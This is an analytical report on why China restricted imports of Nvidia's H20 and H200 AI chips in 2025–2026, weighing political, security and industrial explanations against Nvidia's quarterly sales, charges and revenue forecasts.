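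Reuters reported on 6 November that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips had accumulated in Hong Kong, in an article AsiaOne carried as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, but Beijing had not approved large imports. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times the price a year earlier. MIIT and the NDRC did not respond to Reuters.

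On 17 November Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was "no longer shipping" licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). The American side does not seem to have been the obstacle, since three people told The Information that Kessler had been pressing his staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Nvidia had little reason to send more chips because 600,000 were already in Hong Kong.

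### Why Beijing acted

Press coverage has offered four explanations: offence at an American official's remarks, bargaining with Washington, worry about security, and support for Chinese chipmakers. These are compatible, since the CAC could act on a security concern while the NDRC and MIIT used the occasion to help domestic industry. But they lead to different predictions, and the H200 is a useful test because Beijing dealt with it after the arguments about the H20 had died down.

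US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC on 15 July 2025 that the H20 was only America's "fourth best" chip. He said the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". In China, the word "addicted" recalls the Opium Wars, in which Britain forced the country to accept the drug trade. The FT reported that senior leaders found the remarks insulting and that the three agencies then looked for ways to restrict the H20.

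The timing is consistent with anger at Lutnick's speech, but also with almost any other explanation, because the chip's return to sale was announced in the same week. Bloomberg had reported in September 2024, ten months before Lutnick spoke, that officials were urging companies to choose Chinese chips over the H20. The FT's source close to the regulators, as quoted by Fudzilla, said only that the speech gave them "one more reason". Anger at Lutnick may explain why officials moved quickly in July 2025, but it implies nothing in particular about the H200 and is a poor explanation for import limits that were still in place sixteen months later.

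Tilly Zhang of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics said after the summons that China could now easily put Nvidia's chips "on the negotiating table". Charlie Chai of 86Research thought the warning was mostly symbolic and that Beijing would not drive Nvidia out, because China still needed the chips. The Decoder's *China raises security concerns over Nvidia's H20 chips* quotes both. Beijing mostly became stricter when Washington made concessions, although both views imply that it would relax. It put pressure on H20 buyers after Washington decided to let sales resume, introduced the data-centre rule during a truce in the trade dispute, and first responded to the H200 offer by halting orders.

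Beijing may have refused the H20 in the hope of getting a better chip, and Washington offered one five months later. But Beijing then left most of those better chips in Hong Kong, which would make sense as bargaining only if it was holding out for something better still. US officials said the H20's return was part of a trade for Chinese rare-earth minerals, while Beijing indicated publicly that it was not part of any deal. Reports of the July 2026 permissions attribute them to rising demand for computing power and mention no American concession.

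A security concern would explain the emphasis on government work in Bloomberg's account and the worry about client data in licence applications. The data worry applies less easily to the RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia had designed to avoid the US restrictions that make a licence review necessary. The treatment of the H200 is harder to explain on security grounds, because a government that believed the H20 had a backdoor should also have kept out another chip of the same generation, or at least demanded technical proof first. The conditions reported in July 2026 concerned how many chips a company needed and why a Chinese chip would not do. ByteDance and Tencent, which hold data on huge numbers of people, were among the first to receive the chips.

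A fear of dependence fits the limit better. If Beijing worried that Washington might cut off or disable American chips, it could tolerate 10,000 per company but not several hundred thousand. The Straits Times lists cybersecurity among Beijing's stated reasons for holding up the H200. However, outside observers cannot distinguish a limit meant to reduce dependence from one meant to protect Chinese suppliers.

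Support for domestic chipmakers would explain why Beijing turned away the H20 but admitted some of the more powerful H200s. The H20 is mainly useful for running AI models, and the FT reported that by autumn 2025 senior officials had decided that Chinese chips compared well with the chips Nvidia designed for China. The H200 is good at training, where Chinese chips still fall short. The Information reported that Beijing wanted companies to train models on the permitted H200s and run them on Chinese processors. A government protecting its own industry would block foreign chips only where it had domestic substitutes. It would also ask buyers why they had not bought Chinese chips, as officials did in August 2025 and again in July 2026.

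Officials in the Biden administration had estimated that losing the H20 would make it three to six times more costly for Chinese companies to run advanced models. Beijing may have accepted some of that cost to support Huawei. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the American think tank RAND, argued in August 2025 that Beijing was using uncertainty to reserve enough of the market to absorb Huawei's output, while letting companies buy H20s for the rest. Informal guidance suits that purpose better than a ban because officials can tighten or relax it as domestic supply changes. The later restrictions were tighter than Heim's account suggests, but the limited H200 permissions are consistent with it.

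Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a less powerful Nvidia chip that complies with US export rules, at a list price of over $35 billion. The order does not fit the earlier evidence that Beijing is protecting domestic chipmakers. If Beijing mainly wants to keep the market for weaker chips for Chinese companies, it would probably block most of the order, as it did with the RTX Pro 6000D. If it lets the chips in, either domestic factories cannot meet demand or protecting them matters less than the record so far suggests. Approving much of the order would also be hard to reconcile with a serious fear of American backdoors.

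## What Nvidia's sales and product plans show

### H20 sales by quarter

Nvidia sold no H20s to customers based in China in the quarter to 27 July 2025. The quarter ended four days before the CAC's summons, and Washington had not yet granted a licence, so Chinese pressure can't explain the lack of sales. Nvidia (2025) reported in August that it did sell about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China.

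That sale also recovered a little of the April write-off. Nvidia had set aside a reserve against H20s it expected never to sell, and released $180 million of it after selling some of them. The release added to profit, although Fortune (2025) described it as an addition to revenue.

In the following quarter Nvidia held licences while Chinese officials were leaning on its customers. On the August earnings call Kress said that Nvidia could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s by late October if "geopolitical issues" eased. In November she put the actual figure at about $50 million, according to Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). (The company's 2026 financial year ended in January 2026.)

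| Quarter ending | H20 sales | Total revenue | H20 share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 April 2025 | $4.6 billion | $44.1 billion | 10% |
| 27 July 2025 | about $0.65 billion, none to customers based in China | $46.7 billion | 1.4% |
| 26 October 2025 | about $0.05 billion | $57.0 billion | 0.1% |

Fifty million dollars is 1% of the upper figure of $5 billion and 2.5% of the lower figure of $2 billion. The shortfall of $1.95 billion to $4.95 billion equals 3.4% to 8.7% of that quarter's revenue. Investors saw no shortfall in the results because Nvidia had forecast $54 billion without any H20 shipments to China and beat that by $3 billion.

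### Why sales to China are a different figure

Nvidia billed $2.8 billion to customers in China in the July 2025 quarter, as Fortune reported, although it sold no H20s there. The company also makes gaming cards, networking equipment and computers for cars. A billing address is also weak evidence of where the goods go. Nvidia billed $10.1 billion to Singapore that quarter, and over 99% of the data-centre computing revenue billed there came from customers based in the United States.

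In the October quarter, Nvidia switched from classifying sales by billing address to classifying them by the location of the customer's headquarters. On the new basis, sales to China, including Hong Kong, were $2.97 billion, down from $8.14 billion a year earlier, according to Nvidia's *Form 10-Q*, the quarterly report it files with the US securities regulator. China's share of revenue fell from 23% to 5% over the year, and the H20 made up less than 2% of the remaining Chinese sales. The $2.8 billion reported for the previous quarter was based on billing addresses, so comparing it with the $2.97 billion doesn't show whether Chinese sales rose.

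The filing also restates figures for earlier periods, which suggest that Nvidia lost more than H20 sales. Chinese companies bought about $13.6 billion of Nvidia products in the six months to July 2025. If nearly all of the $4.6 billion of H20s sold in the April quarter went to them, they spent around $4.5 billion a quarter on everything else. That fell by about a third, to $2.9 billion, in the October quarter. Nvidia does not say in the filing which products sold less. Possible causes include the September order against the RTX Pro 6000D and ordinary swings in demand for gaming cards. Sales by customer headquarters are also an imperfect measure of demand within China, since a Chinese manufacturer can build Nvidia chips into machines that it sells abroad.

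### How much of the shortfall Beijing caused

Kress told investors in November 2025 that "sizable purchase orders never materialized", which she attributed to geopolitical issues and an "increasingly competitive market in China". The immediate problem was a lack of orders, since Nvidia had H20s ready to ship and licences to ship some of them.

American licensing probably explains part of the gap between $2 billion and $5 billion. The licences covered only certain products and customers, and Washington granted the first ones after the quarter had begun. But licensing doesn't explain a fall to $50 million, because Kress had based her range on the licences already in hand and the stock that was ready. Licensing may also have reduced sales indirectly, by giving Chinese officials a reason to discourage orders: they reportedly worried about the customer information that Nvidia requested for its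 licence applications.

The unsettled 15% arrangement explains even less. The 15% would have come out of Nvidia's revenue, so Chinese buyers had no reason to hold back unless Nvidia raised its prices to compensate. Nvidia made its $50 million of sales while the arrangement was still unsettled, and Kress did not list it among the reasons for the missing orders.

Domestic competition is harder to separate out. Customers wanted about $7.1 billion worth of H20s in the April quarter, including orders that Nvidia could not ship, though some were probably stocking up in case Washington tightened the rules. Even so, Chinese chipmakers would have had to take over almost all of that business within six months, which is hard to believe if their output was as small as IFP estimated. ByteDance and Alibaba were also still pursuing their H20 orders after officials had begun to discourage them, which would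 be odd if they had found something better. The two reasons overlap, because Beijing was itself steering buyers towards Chinese chips.

That leaves "geopolitical issues", which could refer to either government. In August 2025 Kress had described the issues as a back-and-forth "between the governments and the companies" over what the companies would buy. Nvidia had some reason to be vague, since it was still hoping for Beijing's approval. It was blunter about the H200 a year later, when its *Form 10-Q* (2026), for the quarter to 26 July, stated that the Chinese government had "restricted" sales for which Nvidia already held American licences.

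Chinese pressure therefore probably accounts for most of the first $2 billion of missing sales in the October 2025 quarter. The other $3 billion depended on further licences and orders, and it is impossible to tell how many would have come without the pressure. This estimate relies as much on the press reports about guidance as on Nvidia's accounts.

### From the H20 to the H200

In August 2025 The Information reported that Nvidia had told some of its suppliers to stop work on the H20. Kress said a few days later that Nvidia could still build more if orders and licences arrived, so the halt looks like a temporary step to avoid adding to unsold stock. Nvidia had already taken a $4.5 billion charge, and Chinese regulators were telling its customers not to order, so it had little reason to risk another charge.

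Reuters reported the same month that Nvidia was already developing a more powerful chip to replace the H20 in China, provisionally called the B30A and based on its newer Blackwell generation. The B30A would have used one large piece of silicon where Nvidia's top chip, the B300, used two. It would have had about half the B300's computing power, still far above the limits that the H20 was built to meet.

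Nvidia needed a different strategy for the B30A. It had designed the H20 to fit published limits, but it could sell the B30A only with permission from Washington and, after the summons, from Beijing as well.

Huang's public statements changed in the same way. In August 2025 he said that the US government would decide on a successor to the H20. In September, after the order against the RTX Pro 6000D, he said that Nvidia could serve a market only if the country wanted it to. By October he was saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had gone from 95% to zero. Nvidia's accounts support the zero figure, at least for new sales, but the 95% figure can't be checked against them.

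On the August call Huang valued the Chinese market at about $50 billion that year, if Nvidia could offer competitive products, and suggested it might grow by 50% a year. Nvidia's total revenue for the financial year was $216 billion. Even at the April quarter's rate of $7.1 billion, H20 demand would come to only about $28 billion a year, so his estimate depends on Chinese companies spending far more if they could buy Blackwell chips. Huang was arguing for Blackwell licences at the time, and a large figure supported his case. The estimate still helps explain why Nvidia concentrated on lobbying for a better chip and gave up on the H20.

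The Information reported in November 2025 that the White House had told federal agencies it would not allow Nvidia to sell the B30A to China. In a filing that month, Nvidia said it could not make a competitive data-centre chip for China that both governments would approve. It called itself "effectively foreclosed" from that market and warned that the loss would help its competitors build up customers and software developers worldwide. Companies have a legal incentive to warn of every risk in their filings, and Nvidia makes the same case when it lobbies against export controls. Still, "effectively foreclosed" was an accurate description of its sales in China by then.

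President Trump's decision the following month to allow the H200 let Nvidia avoid one of the two obstacles. Nvidia had not designed the H200 for China and already sold it elsewhere, so it did not need to develop a new chip. But it again prepared more stock than Chinese customers took. In the first half of its 2027 financial year, which ended in July 2026, it recorded a $0.4 billion charge for surplus H200s and purchase commitments, less than a tenth of the H20 charge. Washington had already issued the licences, so this time the obstacle was on the Chinese side.

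Nvidia has since shipped only a fraction of the H200s that its licences allow. According to the filing, shipments to China of chips from the H200's generation, which includes the H20, made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue in the July 2026 quarter. Data-centre revenue was $89.0 billion, so the two chips together brought in less than $890 million from China. Nvidia also pays the 25% import tariff itself because it has not been able to pass any of it on to customers. This makes the sales less attractive, but a chip with the company's average gross margin of 75% would still earn about 50% if the tariff applied to the full sale price.

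The July figure of $890 million is hard to reconcile with the 600,000 H200s that Reuters reported in Hong Kong in early November 2026. At an assumed $20,000 each, it would pay for fewer than 45,000 chips. Nvidia could have sold the rest between August and October, but those sales would have brought in roughly $11 billion. Its revenue that quarter was only $7.8 billion above a forecast that assumed no such sales, so its other sales would have had to fall well short of the forecast. Perhaps traders brought many of the chips in from other countries, or the 600,000 estimate is too high.

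### Forecasts without Chinese data-centre sales

In August 2025 Nvidia left H20 shipments to China out of its forecast for the next quarter. In November it left out all data-centre computing revenue from China, and it has done so in every forecast since. The table shows the midpoint of each forecast.

| Quarter ending | Forecast (billions) | Actual revenue (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $54.0 | $57.0 |
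| January 2026 | $65.0 | $68.1 |
| April 2026 | $78.0 | $81.6 |
| July 2026 | $91.0 | $96.2 |
| October 2026 | $108.0 | $115.8 |
| January 2027 | $130.0 | |

Nvidia may have expected some AI chip sales in China even though it left them out of its forecasts. It sold H20s in the October 2025 quarter and H200s in the July 2026 quarter, after forecasting none for either quarter. Excluding these sales spares the company from explaining a shortfall each time the US or Chinese government changes its policy. The forecasts still include gaming cards and networking equipment sold to Chinese customers.

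Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that Nvidia published its latest results on 17 November 2026, with Kress as interim chief executive because Huang had stepped down. Revenue in the quarter to 25 October was $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, which is a week longer than usual, and again assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China, according to a summary of the filing in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

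Growth on this scale has made the H20 dispute financially small for Nvidia. The full $5 billion that the company might have earned from the H20 in the October 2025 quarter equals about four days' revenue a year later. Huang's $50 billion market would still matter, but Nvidia has doubled its sales without it. Beijing can therefore do less immediate damage to Nvidia by refusing its chips than it could in early 2025, when the H20 alone brought in a tenth of revenue.

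The reported Chinese orders for the RTX Pro 5500, worth more than a quarter of the current quarterly forecast at list price, could change that. Nvidia reports its workstation chips separately, under edge computing, so the forecast's exclusion of Chinese data-centre revenue might not cover them. But edge computing brought in only $8.2 billion in the October 2026 quarter, so the forecast can hardly include more than a small part of these orders. The main uncertainty is whether Beijing will let the chips in.
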